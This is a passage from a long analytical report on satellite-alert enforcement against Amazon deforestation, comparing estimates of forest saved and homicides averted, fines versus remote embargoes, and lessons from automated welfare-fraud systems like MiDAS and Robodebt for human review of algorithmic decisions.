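**Farmers who respond.** Ferreira da Silva Filho also used clouds to estimate how farmers react. Each extra percentage point in the chance of a fine saved about 150 square kilometres of forest a year. Nearly all of this came from people who cleared less because the risk had risen, and only about 10 square kilometres came from landholders who cleared less after a fine. The contribution of the alerts is then

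3 points × 150 km² = 450 km² a year

or about 6% of average clearing in that decade.

The chapter also suggests that farmers may have switched to fire to escape detection, because fire was more common in clearings where DETER detected a larger share. This evidence is weak because the same chapter shows that DETER detects burnt clearings more easily. Fire may therefore have increased detection, rather than detection leading farmers to use fire.

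### Why estimates of the forest saved differ so much

Assunção and colleagues used their results to simulate forest clearing from 2007 to 2016 under weaker enforcement. PRODES recorded 69,500 square kilometres of clearing in those years. In the simulations, clearing would have reached 338,000 square kilometres with no fines and 279,000 with fines at the level of 2002 to 2004, before DETER.

*Estimating the Value of Near-Real-Time Satellite Information for Monitoring Deforestation* (Mullan, Biggs and colleagues, 2022) gives an even higher figure for the forest saved. It counts both DETER's direct effect and how much DETER weakened the tendency of high prices for farm products to encourage land clearing.

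*Getting Greener by Going Black* (Assunção and Rocha, 2014) gives a much smaller estimate for the effect of Brazil's list of priority municipalities, which the government targeted for stricter enforcement from 2008. It found that clearing from 2008 to 2011 would have been 54% higher without the list.

| Source | Compared with | Period | Forest saved (km²) | Average per year (km²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
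| Mullan and colleagues | No DETER, including effects through prices | 2001–2015 | 467,000–471,000 | about 31,000 |
| Assunção and colleagues | No fines | 2007–2016 | 268,500 | 26,850 |
| Assunção and colleagues | Fines at their level before DETER | 2007–2016 | 209,500 | 20,950 |
| *Getting Greener by Going Black* | No priority list | 2008–2011 | 11,218 | about 2,800 |
| Ferreira da Silva Filho | No extra fines from alerts | 2011–2020 | about 4,500 | 450 |

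The highest yearly figure is almost 70 times the lowest, largely because the authors make different comparisons. The 26,850 is an estimate of the effect of all enforcement, while the 450 covers only the fines that IBAMA would not have issued without alerts. The estimates also overlap because the priority list worked mainly by bringing in more inspectors, so adding them would count some forest twice.

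The authors also disagree about how much a single fine achieves. The average of 10.5 fines in 521 municipalities is about 5,470 a year, so the simulation without fines implies

26,850 km² / 5,470 fines ≈ 4.9 km² per fine

In Ferreira da Silva Filho's estimate, raising the chance of a fine by one percentage point leads to fines in about 50 more squares and saves 150 square kilometres, or 3 per square. A square with any fines had about three, so each fine saved roughly 1 square kilometre. The 26,850 figure is larger than the 450 figure because it comes from removing about twelve times as many fines and assuming that each one saves five times as much area.

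The totals in the larger simulations are hard to take literally. Clearing 338,000 square kilometres in ten years would mean 33,800 a year, more than in any year since INPE began measuring in 1988. Even the milder simulation implies an average of 27,900 a year, about as much as was cleared in 2004, the worst year of that decade. The simulations also imply that other policies of the period, such as new protected areas and the soy traders' agreement not to buy from newly cleared land, had little effect.

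Assunção and colleagues probably went wrong by observing modest changes in enforcement caused by clouds and extrapolating in a straight line to a forest without any fines. That extrapolation may be reasonable for a few more or fewer fines but far off for thousands. The estimate of 450 most directly measures what the alerts added, but it may be too low, because ranchers who know about DETER may be cautious even where no alert leads to a fine.

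### Fewer homicides

Enforcement against clearing may also save lives. In much of the Amazon, people use violence to take and hold public land, so making illegal clearing less profitable could give them less reason to fight over it. But enforcement could also push people who lose income from clearing into other crime.

Araujo, Possebom and Setti (2025), in *DETERring more than Deforestation*, used the cloud method to find out which effect is larger. They estimate that each fine in a municipality reduces the homicide rate the next year by 0.728 per 100,000 people. The average municipality had 9.87 fines and 39,480 inhabitants, so the total for 521 municipalities is

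0.728 × 9.87 × 0.3948 × 521 ≈ 1,477 fewer homicides a year

They describe this as a 15% reduction. The region's homicide rate rose by more than half between 2006 and 2016, so they are claiming that it would have risen further without enforcement.

This estimate depends on the same assumptions about clouds, and its margin of error is even wider, from about 80 to 2,900 deaths a year. The homicide measure also includes suicides and deaths of undetermined intent, because death records in the Amazon often misclassify killings. Araujo and colleagues report similar results with other measures of violence. They credit DETER with the whole reduction, but the calculation covers every fine, including those IBAMA would have issued without an alert.

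### Alerts where enforcement is weaker

Most countries with tropical forest have satellite alerts but no agency as active as IBAMA. *The impact of near-real-time deforestation alerts across the tropics* (Moffette et al., 2021) examines deforestation in 22 countries after the free GLAD alerts became available. In Africa, the probability of deforestation fell by 18% compared with its 2011–2016 average where organisations had subscribed to the alerts. The study found no effect in South America or Asia.

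The benefit in Africa was greater in protected areas and logging concessions, where someone was already responsible for protecting the forest. That fits the idea that alerts help people who can act on them. But organisations chose whether to subscribe, and those that did may have been planning to protect the forest better anyway.

*Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring in the Peruvian Amazon* (Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen, 2021) reports an experiment that avoids this problem because the researchers chose at random which of 76 indigenous communities received alerts. In about half of them, residents received training, payment and monthly satellite alerts they could open on a smartphone. They patrolled the places shown and reported back to the community, which could deal with any deforestation itself or call the authorities.

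Forest loss in these communities was 52% lower than in the others in the first year, a saving of about 8.4 hectares per community, but only 21% lower in the second. The experiment shows that alerts can help without an inspector who issues fines, provided somebody nearby goes to look. It doesn't show what the alerts would have done alone, because the residents who received them were also trained and paid. A control group that patrolled without alerts would have separated the effect of the alerts from that of the training and pay.

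### How much does an unpaid fine deter?

A person deciding whether to break the law has reason to care about three things, which multiply:

expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of punishment once detected × loss actually borne

Satellites mainly raise the chance that an offence is detected. Collecting penalties has been a serious weakness in Brazil, where offenders usually pay less than 5% of the value of their fines. Wallace Lopes, who gave Mongabay that figure, was arguing against a bill to restrict embargoes, so he had a reason to stress how weak fines are, but Assunção and colleagues also describe collection rates as low.

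Suppose a rancher illegally clears 100 hectares, with a 40% chance of detection and a 22% chance of punishment after detection. These chances are in line with the figures for DETER above, but those figures apply to whole squares, so the risk for one rancher is probably lower. The fine is 5,000 reais per hectare, or 500,000 in total. An embargo costs the rancher 150,000 reais in income from the land over three years and 50,000 because credit for the rest of the farm becomes harder to get. The amounts in reais are invented, though the fine is close to the 1,000 euros per hectare that Ferreira da Silva Filho gives as typical.

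| Penalty | Detection | Punishment once detected | Loss borne (reais) | Expected penalty (reais) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, if paid in full | 40% | 22% | 500,000 | 44,000 |
| Fine, with 5% paid | 40% | 22% | 25,000 | 2,200 |
| Embargo at the same rate | 40% | 22% | 200,000 | 17,600 |
| Embargo, with more cases handled from a desk | 40% | 60% | 200,000 | 48,000 |

The fine is nominally more than twice as severe as the embargo, but the embargo's expected cost is eight times as high. Doubling the chance of detection to 80% would raise the fine's expected cost to only 4,400 reais, while collecting half of each fine would raise it to 22,000 without better satellites.

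Even the 48,000 reais in the last row is slightly less than one year's income from the cleared land in this example. That amount might deter a rancher who expected little profit, but one who expected to use the land for decades might still clear it. The embargo also costs the rancher less if he or she can get around it, for example by selling the cattle through another farm.

There is separate evidence that losing credit matters. In 2008 Brazil made farm credit in the Amazon conditional on environmental and land documents. *The Effect of Rural Credit on Deforestation* (Assunção, Gandour and colleagues, 2020) compared municipalities on either side of the rule's boundary and found that the rule substantially reduced clearing, mainly where cattle ranching was the leading activity.

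Low payment rates are consistent with the cloud studies, because those studies use fines to measure visits by inspectors. Inspectors who arrive in time can also seize a tractor or stop the work, and Mongabay reports that IBAMA uses immediate measures such as seizure in 70% of its raids. The studies' estimates therefore can't simply be applied to embargoes issued from a desk, since an official working remotely can block a loan but can't seize equipment.

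### How many clearings lead to action?

From 2011 to 2020, an average of 22% of the squares with clearing and an alert had a fine that same year. The chance of a fine for any one clearing was probably lower, because each square covers 225 square kilometres and a single fine counts for the whole square.

IBAMA says it embargoes about 500,000 hectares a year in the Amazon, and INPE estimated that people cleared about 580,000 hectares there in the year to July 2025. If every embargo applied to land cleared that year, embargoes would cover 86% of the cleared area. The real share must be lower, because many embargoes apply to land cleared in earlier years.

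These numbers still suggest that IBAMA now reaches much more of the cleared area than the old figures for fines imply. Embargoing large clearings first would have this effect, because it can cover most of the area even if many small clearings go unpenalized.

### The record low of 2026

DETER recorded 2,874 square kilometres of clearing in the Amazon between August 2025 and July 2026, the lowest total since the current series began in 2016, as Brandão (2026) reported in *Desmatamento na Amazônia cai 36,87% no último ano*. PRODES, which is more complete, later recorded 3,335 square kilometres for the same period, the lowest figure since 1988 according to AsiaOne's *Brazil says Amazon deforestation fell to the lowest level since 1988* (2026).

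| Amazon clearing | August 2024 to July 2025 | August 2025 to July 2026 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETER | 4,495 km² | 2,874 km² | 36% |
| PRODES | 5,796 km² (first estimate) | 3,335 km² | about 42% |

The decline is probably real. PRODES may miss some clearing by people who know its limits, as Richards and colleagues argued about an earlier period, but other monitoring also shows a large fall. MapBiomas' *RAD 2025 Destaques* (2026) reports that clearing in the Amazon fell from 1.25 million hectares in 2022 to 289,000 in 2025.

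Supporters of remote embargoes give them much of the credit for the decline in clearing. Márcio Astrini, who heads the Climate Observatory, a network of environmental groups, told Mongabay that the embargoes had contributed to the record declines. Marina Silva expanded their use when she became environment minister in 2023, and clearing in the Amazon fell by 37% that year.

The longer record makes it hard to credit embargoes alone for reductions in clearing. Clearing had already fallen by nearly 85% in less than a decade after 2004, before IBAMA issued any remote embargoes. After the agency introduced them in 2016, yearly clearing rose from 7,078 square kilometres to 12,474 in 2022. In *Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon falls to its lowest year on record* (2026), Ritchie groups the yearly figures by president and finds that clearing fell by about three quarters in both of Lula's periods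 in office. A government that wants less clearing usually changes many policies at once.

By February 2026, 70 of the 81 Brazilian municipalities with the most clearing had joined a federal programme to reduce it, and the Amazon Fund was paying for enforcement and prevention, according to Mongabay's *Amazon deforestation on pace to be the lowest on record says Brazil* (2026). The new farm-credit rule can't explain much of the fall in deforestation, since banks applied it for only six weeks. Some ranchers may still have cleared less because they expected the rule to return.

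Comparing the Amazon with the Cerrado controls for some of these other causes. INPE's *Brasil alcança menores taxas de desmatamento da série histórica na Amazônia* reports that clearing in the latest PRODES year fell by 41.8% in the Amazon and 23.8% in the Cerrado. If the fall in the Cerrado reflects causes common to both regions, such as farm prices and national politics, the remaining 18 percentage points of the Amazon's fall would be due to causes specific to the Amazon, including the municipal programme, field inspections and collective embargoes. IBAMA also issues remote embargoes in the Cerrado, so the comparison may understate their effect.

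None of the studies of DETER described above isolates remote embargoes. Assunção and colleagues' data end in 2016, the year IBAMA introduced remote embargoes, and Ferreira da Silva Filho measured fines up to 2020. *Department of Economics study* (Baggott, 2024) reports that University of Toronto economists and colleagues found a 43% reduction in deforestation, but this was the combined effect of satellite monitoring, targeted municipalities and quick penalties.

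IBAMA's threshold for collective embargoes, 80 square kilometres of forest loss in a year, might allow a better test. Researchers could compare municipalities just above the threshold with those just below it. If clearing later fell further in those above it, the embargoes would be the likely cause, unless another programme used the same cut-off.

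## Does human review catch the mistakes of automated detection?

Some governments have used software to accuse people and demand money from them before anyone checked their cases. The best-documented examples, from Michigan and Australia, concern welfare benefits rather than the environment. Both programs used real income records to reach conclusions that the records couldn't support.

### Two programs that averaged people's wages

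In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to look for benefit fraud. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS spread them evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,000 in the first six weeks, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other seven, would appear to have earned about $460 a week while claiming benefits.

MiDAS then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire that didn't explain the suspicion. If the claimant didn't reply or gave any affirmative answer, the system automatically recorded fraud, according to *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), Midpage's summary of a lawsuit over MiDAS. Benefits stopped at once. The state added a penalty of four times the debt and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

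Australia's Robodebt scheme did much the same with yearly income. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains that Robodebt assumed steady earnings throughout the year. A student who earned A$13,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months would seem to have had A$500 of unreported earnings in every fortnight of the claim. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the letters didn't say how the government had calculated the debt, and recipients had to disprove it with payslips and bank statements.

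| | MiDAS, Michigan | Robodebt, Australia |
|---|---|---|
| People accused | 49,910 | about 433,000 |
| Errors found later | 85% of the computer's own fraud findings reversed | Every debt based on averaging cancelled |
| Automatic decisions or averaging ended | August 2015, after 22 months | November 2019, after about four years |
| Compensation | $20 million, approved in January 2024 | About A$112 million paid in 2022, and A$475 million more approved in June 2026 |

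The 85% comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), which covers every fraud penalty that a claimant had not appealed. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported a more widely quoted figure, 93%, from a first review of only some of the cases. The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

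Compensation took longer, and a court gave the settlement final approval more than ten years after MiDAS began, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Just over 3,000 people share the money, according to *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, a notice from their lawyers, Pitt McGehee Palmer Bonanni & Rivers. Legal News reports that the Michigan Supreme Court had limited the case to people who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015.

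*Accountability and justice*, a call for a public inquiry, puts the Australian debts at A$1.73 billion. The report of that inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, describes heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, almost three years before the government stopped averaging. The commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023). The government cancelled the averaged debts as a group, so there is no case-by-case error rate to compare with Michigan's.

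Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists the two compensation sums. About 125,000 people are due compensation, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the debts the government tried to collect.

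### A good record, used to prove too much

The wage totals in Michigan were mostly real, just as a PRODES outline nearly always shows a real loss of vegetation. MiDAS went wrong later, when it inferred weekly earnings from a quarterly total and an intent to cheat from an overpayment. The agency says that most people whose fraud findings it reversed had received money they weren't entitled to, but hadn't meant to commit fraud.

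Penalising a landholder over a PRODES outline also requires showing that the clearing was illegal and linking the property to the person responsible. Sharper satellite images can't show whether the clearing had a permit, just as more accurate wage totals wouldn't have made MiDAS fair.

The error rates in Michigan don't carry over to Brazil, though. MiDAS assumed steady earnings for people who had just lost a job, so it was bound to fail often. An official who assumes that a clearing in the Amazon is illegal will be right about nine times in ten, and IBAMA's permit search removes some of the remaining mistakes.

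Anyone who had looked at a few cases in Michigan would have seen the problem. With 85% of the findings wrong, a random sample of 20 should have contained about 17 mistakes. An error rate of 2% to 5%, the rough range for remote embargoes if the permit search works fairly well, is much harder to notice because a sample of 20 could easily contain no mistakes.

### What Michigan's investigators let through

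Some of the Michigan cases did have a human reviewer. The computer opened them, but then passed them to an investigator.

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases rechecked | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Investigators seem to have done better than the computer, but about 9,900 of the findings they handled were still wrong. The comparison is imperfect because the agency may have sent them different kinds of cases. The recheck also covered only penalties, so it doesn't show how many false accusations the investigators threw out.

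The reason they failed is clearer. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) breaks down the first 14,454 of these cases to be rechecked. The agency reversed 6,872 of them, and in 72% of the reversals the original finding relied on averaged quarterly wages. Reversals for all other reasons made up only about 13% of the rechecked cases. The investigators had apparently accepted the same figures as the computer. To do better, they needed weekly wages from employers, who the agency says were often unwilling to provide them.

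### Do reviewers defer to the machine?

Automation bias means relying too much on a machine's output and discounting evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. An agency can accidentally encourage this bias, for example by letting reviewers approve an embargo with one click but requiring a written explanation to reject it.

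Mistakes also become harder to spot as they become rarer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. An official looking for the occasional bad alert among hundreds of good ones has a similar task, so a more accurate detector could make its reviewer less careful.

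Many of the experiments aren't much like an official's job. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online participants, who judged things like whether a criminal would reoffend and had no stake in the answer. When experts worked on a task from their own job, the bias was much weaker or absent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly criticizes research on human oversight as mostly artificial checking tasks and theory.

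There is good evidence that people can defer to a machine, but not that trained officials always will. The officials' main failing may even be that they defer too little.

### Judges who overruled the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied human review by bail judges in a large American city in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. The judges decided whether defendants could go free before trial. An algorithm gave them a risk score and a recommendation, which they were free to ignore. They rejected 12% of its recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of its recommendations to detain high-risk ones, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

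It is difficult to compare the judges' results with the algorithm's, because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues therefore estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release, releasing the same share of defendants as each judge did. Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges on average. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of them did no better than if they had overruled it at random.

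The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They used facts that it didn't, such as drug problems and whether the defendant could afford bail. The weaker judges were more easily swayed by irrelevant events. After hearing the case of someone who had committed a violent felony while on release, they released fewer of the next defendants. The sample was only 62 judges, according to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms.

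Public pressure didn't help either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a re-election vote, judges were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain, but defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

The form of a system's output also affects what reviewers decide. In 2011, Kentucky added a recommendation to the risk prediction that judges already received. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that their bail decisions changed, although the predictions stayed the same. An agency could therefore get different decisions from the same satellite data depending on whether it labels a case "possible clearing" or "embargo recommended".

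### A trial in which review worked

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in an American child protection agency, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers had to decide quickly which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random part of the sample, they could also see, but didn't have to follow, an algorithm's score from 1 to 20 based on the family's past contact with child welfare services.

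Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose cases came with the score, even though the teams investigated about as many families as before. The teams didn't simply choose the families with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that they paid more attention to what the caller had just reported when the family's history was already summarised.

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because that was neither legal nor practical. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how the algorithm would have done alone, and concluded that it would probably have done worse than the teams. That conclusion is less certain than the fall in hospital admissions, which comes directly from the experiment.

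The social workers had something in common with the best judges and not with Michigan's investigators. They knew things that the machine did not.

### Four things a reviewer needs

**Independent evidence** matters most in human review. Suppose a permit database lacks 20% of valid permits. A second official who searches the same database will miss the same ones, however careful the search. If the second official can use a separate source that also lacks 20%, and the gaps are unrelated, only 4% of valid permits will be missing from both.

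*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) warns that automation bias is most dangerous when the reviewer is under time pressure, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative. The reviewer needs enough time to follow up a doubt, which may mean waiting days for a state agency to reply rather than spending longer at the screen.

A reviewer also needs the authority to reject cases, in practice as well as on paper. The government's target for embargoed area made it harder for IBAMA officials to do so, because each rejection left the agency further from the target. A manager who counts cases closed per day also makes rejecting them harder.

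**Feedback on errors** is easy to neglect. An official who signs an embargo may never hear that the owner won an appeal a year later, and so can't learn which kinds of cases go wrong. Airport security partly solves this problem with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then shows screeners whether they spotted them. An environmental agency could likewise add old cases it knows to be wrong to the ones officials review. That would show how often officials catch mistakes, and might keep them alert to rare ones.

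The next table uses invented numbers to show why it isn't enough to ask whether reviewers reject some cases. In it, 50 of 1,000 proposed embargoes are wrong.

| Reviewer | Wrongful embargoes stopped | Justified embargoes stopped | Share of issued embargoes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| Rejects 30% at random | 15 | 285 | 5% |
| Uses separate evidence | 30 | 19 | 2% |

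The second reviewer looks the most independent of the three, but its review doesn't make landholders who get an embargo any more likely to deserve it. The third reviewer does much better but still leaves 20 mistakes.

### What an official can check in 48 minutes

An IBAMA official who issues ten remote embargoes in an eight-hour day has 48 minutes for each, including the paperwork. The agency gives ten as the maximum, so most cases may get longer. For many questions 48 minutes is plenty, because the official can either find the answer on the screen or can't get it from a desk.

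| Possible mistake | What an official can check from a desk | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud shadow or seasonal change | Images from other dates and sensors | Usually those images |
| Wrong date | Images from just before and after the cut-off | The same images, unless cloud hid the land |
| Felled orchard or plantation | Older high-resolution images that show planted rows | The owner's records or a site visit |
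| Missing permit | The national database and some state portals | The owner's copy or the agency that issued it |
| Misdrawn boundary | Whether the overlap is a narrow strip along the edge | A survey or title documents |
| Somebody else cleared the land | Older versions of the registry | Sale records, witnesses or a police investigation |

The official is well placed to catch the first two mistakes, but checking for the last three depends on the same incomplete databases that let the case through. Someone outside the agency usually has the missing evidence.

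A rule like Rio de Janeiro's, under which software writes the technical report, makes this worse if the official reads only the report, because the official can then check whether the report is complete and consistent but not whether it is true.

Doubling the desk time spent on each remote embargo would take only about one more full-time official, since roughly 2,000 embargoes a year, at ten a day, take 200 working days. The extra time would help only if the official used it to contact state agencies or owners.

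### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, people can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

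The word "solely" seems to let an agency avoid the rule by adding an official who signs whatever the computer produces. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this. Their guidance says the human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The case concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied her score to the lender. SCHUFA had argued that it only provided a number and that the lender made the decision.

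Under Brazil's farm-credit rule, the environment ministry plays a role similar to SCHUFA's, and the bank plays the lender's. European law doesn't apply in Brazil, but by the court's reasoning the process would still count as automated even with a bank employee at the end.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

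Even then, the article may not cover much satellite enforcement. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes criminal law enforcement and credit scoring but not environmental fines as such. The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, which may rule out simple arithmetic such as Robodebt's averaging or laying one map over another. Article 22 is broader in this respect because it applies to any automated processing of personal data, but it protects individuals and not companies.

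Brazil's data protection law lets people ask for a review of a fully automated decision. In 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed a clause that would have required the reviewer to be a person.

The bill on artificial intelligence that a Senate committee approved on 4 November 2026 would go further by requiring human supervision in environmental cases. It would also create a national system of digital environmental evidence, but the new technology would not replace clearing permits or environmental licences, Senado Federal reports. The Senate's environment committee considers the bill next and can approve it without a vote of the full chamber, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 1297, de 2026* (2026).

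The bill would change little for remote embargoes if a signature counts as supervision, because an official already signs them. It could matter more for the credit list, where no official decides individual cases, but only if a program that overlays two maps counts as artificial intelligence.

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, doubts that such rules protect people. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. The rules may then do harm, because they make a faulty system look safe and let the agency blame an employee. Green proposes that agencies first show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a say on whether to allow it.

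This is a convincing criticism of rules that require a human reviewer without specifying what that person must be able to do. The child protection trial shows that pessimism about human review can go too far. But it is also the sort of evidence Green asks for, and a government could run a similar trial on embargoes before making review compulsory.

### The case against compulsory review

Checking every case costs money. DATAGRO counted 5.4 million PRODES detections on Brazilian rural properties. Spending 48 minutes on each would take 540,000 working days, or a year's work for about 2,450 officials. IBAMA has about 750 inspectors. Far fewer detections matter for credit, and banks could check only farmers who apply for a loan. Even so, an agency with a fixed budget may have to choose between a quick review of every case and a thorough review of a small sample. The thorough review is better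 at finding a faulty rule, such as wage averaging, but it doesn't help people whose cases are outside the sample.

Waiting for review can also allow more forest to be cleared. If a rancher clears 5 hectares a day and the alert waits ten days for a reviewer, the rancher will have cleared another 50 hectares before anyone makes a decision. Almost all of that delay comes from the queue rather than the review itself, so an agency could reduce it by reviewing cases of active clearing first. This objection, like the one to prior notice, is weak where the trees are already gone.

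Officials are also inconsistent, as the bail judges were, and some are dishonest. Anyone who can stop a penalty can take a bribe to do it, or do it as a favour to a neighbour. Officials in Punjab have reasons not to confirm a crop fire even when they find a burnt field. A program applies the same rule to a powerful rancher and a poor one, provided nobody can tamper with the property registry or the thresholds. Agencies can limit inconsistency and corruption among reviewers by assigning cases at random, requiring a recorded reason whenever a reviewer stops a penalty, and having a second official recheck some of those decisions, though these steps add to the cost.

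Agencies can reduce the amount of review by letting the penalty take effect and checking only the cases that people contest. Speed cameras work roughly like this in many countries, and few people object, because the fine is small and a driver can usually tell whether the accusation is plausible. The approach worked badly in Michigan, where people resolved 4,955 fraud cases through appeals and left 62,784 unchallenged. When the agency later rechecked the unchallenged cases, it reversed about 70% of them.

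## What changes when a detection leads to physical force?

When Michigan reversed its fraud findings, it could at least return the money. An appeal can't restore a burnt excavator or a life, so checks before the use of force matter much more.

### Burnt excavators and sunken ships

In August 2025 IBAMA, the Federal Police and other Brazilian agencies raided illegal gold mines in the Sararé Indigenous Territory in Mato Grosso. Brasil de Fato's *Brazil destroys illegal mining camps in Amazon’s most impacted Indigenous territory* (2025) reports that a court had ordered the operation, that the territory already had 1,814 mining alerts that year, and that the agencies destroyed 100 excavators, 312 engines and 428 camps.

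Alerts can show agents where to go, but the agents decide at the site what to burn. An excavator in a mining pit beside fuel and pumps is much better evidence of mining than an image of bare ground. Brazil's constitution also forbids mining on Indigenous land unless Congress authorises it, so agents there are very unlikely to have overlooked a valid permit. In raids on the Madeira River, more than 100 officers used satellite data to map 400 square kilometres of damage. They dismantled 277 mining rafts, together worth about $6.8 million, according to The Independent.

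Agents burn the machines because they can rarely haul them out. Wallace Lopes of the agents' association told Mongabay that miners would be using any left behind again "within 10 minutes". Agents do this under a 2008 decree, which IBAMA used in early 2026 to disable 23 dredges and 12 barges on two other Indigenous lands, according to AgriBrasilis' *Environmental Report Brazil & Latin America* (2026). The decree allows agents to destroy equipment when they can't move or guard it, or when leaving it would endanger people or the environment. They have to record its condition and value, and an owner who contests the decision can base a claim on that record.

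The most likely innocent victim is a company that rented out an excavator without knowing what it would be used for, or had it stolen. Agents at the mine can see what the machine is doing, but they can't tell whether its owner knew.

It is hard to tell how much the destruction achieves. IBAMA has disabled nearly 400 excavators in Sararé since 2023, yet in 2025 illegal mining affected the territory more than any other Indigenous land. Mining might have been worse without the raids, but miners could evidently replace the machines.

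Indonesia sank more than 500 fishing vessels, most of them foreign, while Susi Pudjiastuti was fisheries minister from 2014 to 2019. Satellite tracking could direct a patrol to a suspicious vessel, but officers had to board it to check the crew's papers, nets and catch. The fisheries law lets officers burn or sink a foreign vessel on sufficient preliminary evidence, though in most cases a court ruled first.

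The Indonesian government had less practical need to destroy what it seized than IBAMA did, because it already held many of the vessels in port. It sank them mainly to deter others and to stop the owners from buying them back at auction. *Rapid and lasting gains from solving illegal fishing* (Cabral, Mayorga and colleagues, 2018) used transponder signals and satellite images of fishing lamps to measure the results, and found that foreign fishing fell by more than 90%. Indonesia had also banned foreign fishing vessels and the transfer of catches at sea, so the decline can't be attributed to the sinkings alone.

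### How sure does an agency need to be?

Let *p* be the probability that the suspect is guilty. C1 is the cost of acting against an innocent party, and C2 is the cost of not acting against a guilty one. If the agency acts, it does harm only when the suspect is innocent, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × C2. Acting is better when

(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2

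which rearranges to

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

This is the rule given earlier for forest alerts, with *w* equal to C1 divided by C2.

| Cost of a wrongful action compared with a missed offender | Required probability of guilt | Wrongful actions per 1,000, if every case is exactly at the threshold | Test cases without a single error needed to show that the system meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 500 | 5 |
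| 9 to 1 | 90% | 100 | 29 |
| 99 to 1 | 99% | 10 | 299 |

The last column assumes that testers choose cases at random and want 95% confidence. Moving from 90% to 99% means eliminating nine tenths of the system's errors, and confirming that improvement takes about ten times as many test cases.

An agency usually has more than two options. Suppose agents find an excavator near a mine and can do nothing, seal it for a week, or destroy it. The harm in this invented example is in points:

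| Option | If the owner is innocent | If the owner is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 |
| Seal the machine | 5 | 2 |
| Destroy it | 90 | 0 |

If the agents cannot seal the machine, they should destroy it once they are more than 90% sure. If they can seal it, they should do so once they are more than about 38% sure, and destroy it only above about 98%. The option of a reversible hold, such as an embargo, therefore makes it reasonable to act on weaker evidence, but it also makes irreversible action harder to justify.

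If miners break the seal, as Lopes's point about the ten minutes suggests, sealing prevents no damage and the threshold for destruction falls back to 90%. That argument applies to a dredge deep in the forest, but not to a fishing boat under guard in a harbour.

**A quick check** can be better still. If checking loses 1 point, including any damage done in the meantime, and always gives the right answer, it is the best choice whenever the probability of guilt is between 10% and about 99%. Real checks are less reliable, but when a mistake loses 90 points, even a mediocre check may be worth making, provided it uses evidence the original system didn't have.

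### Where the rule falls short

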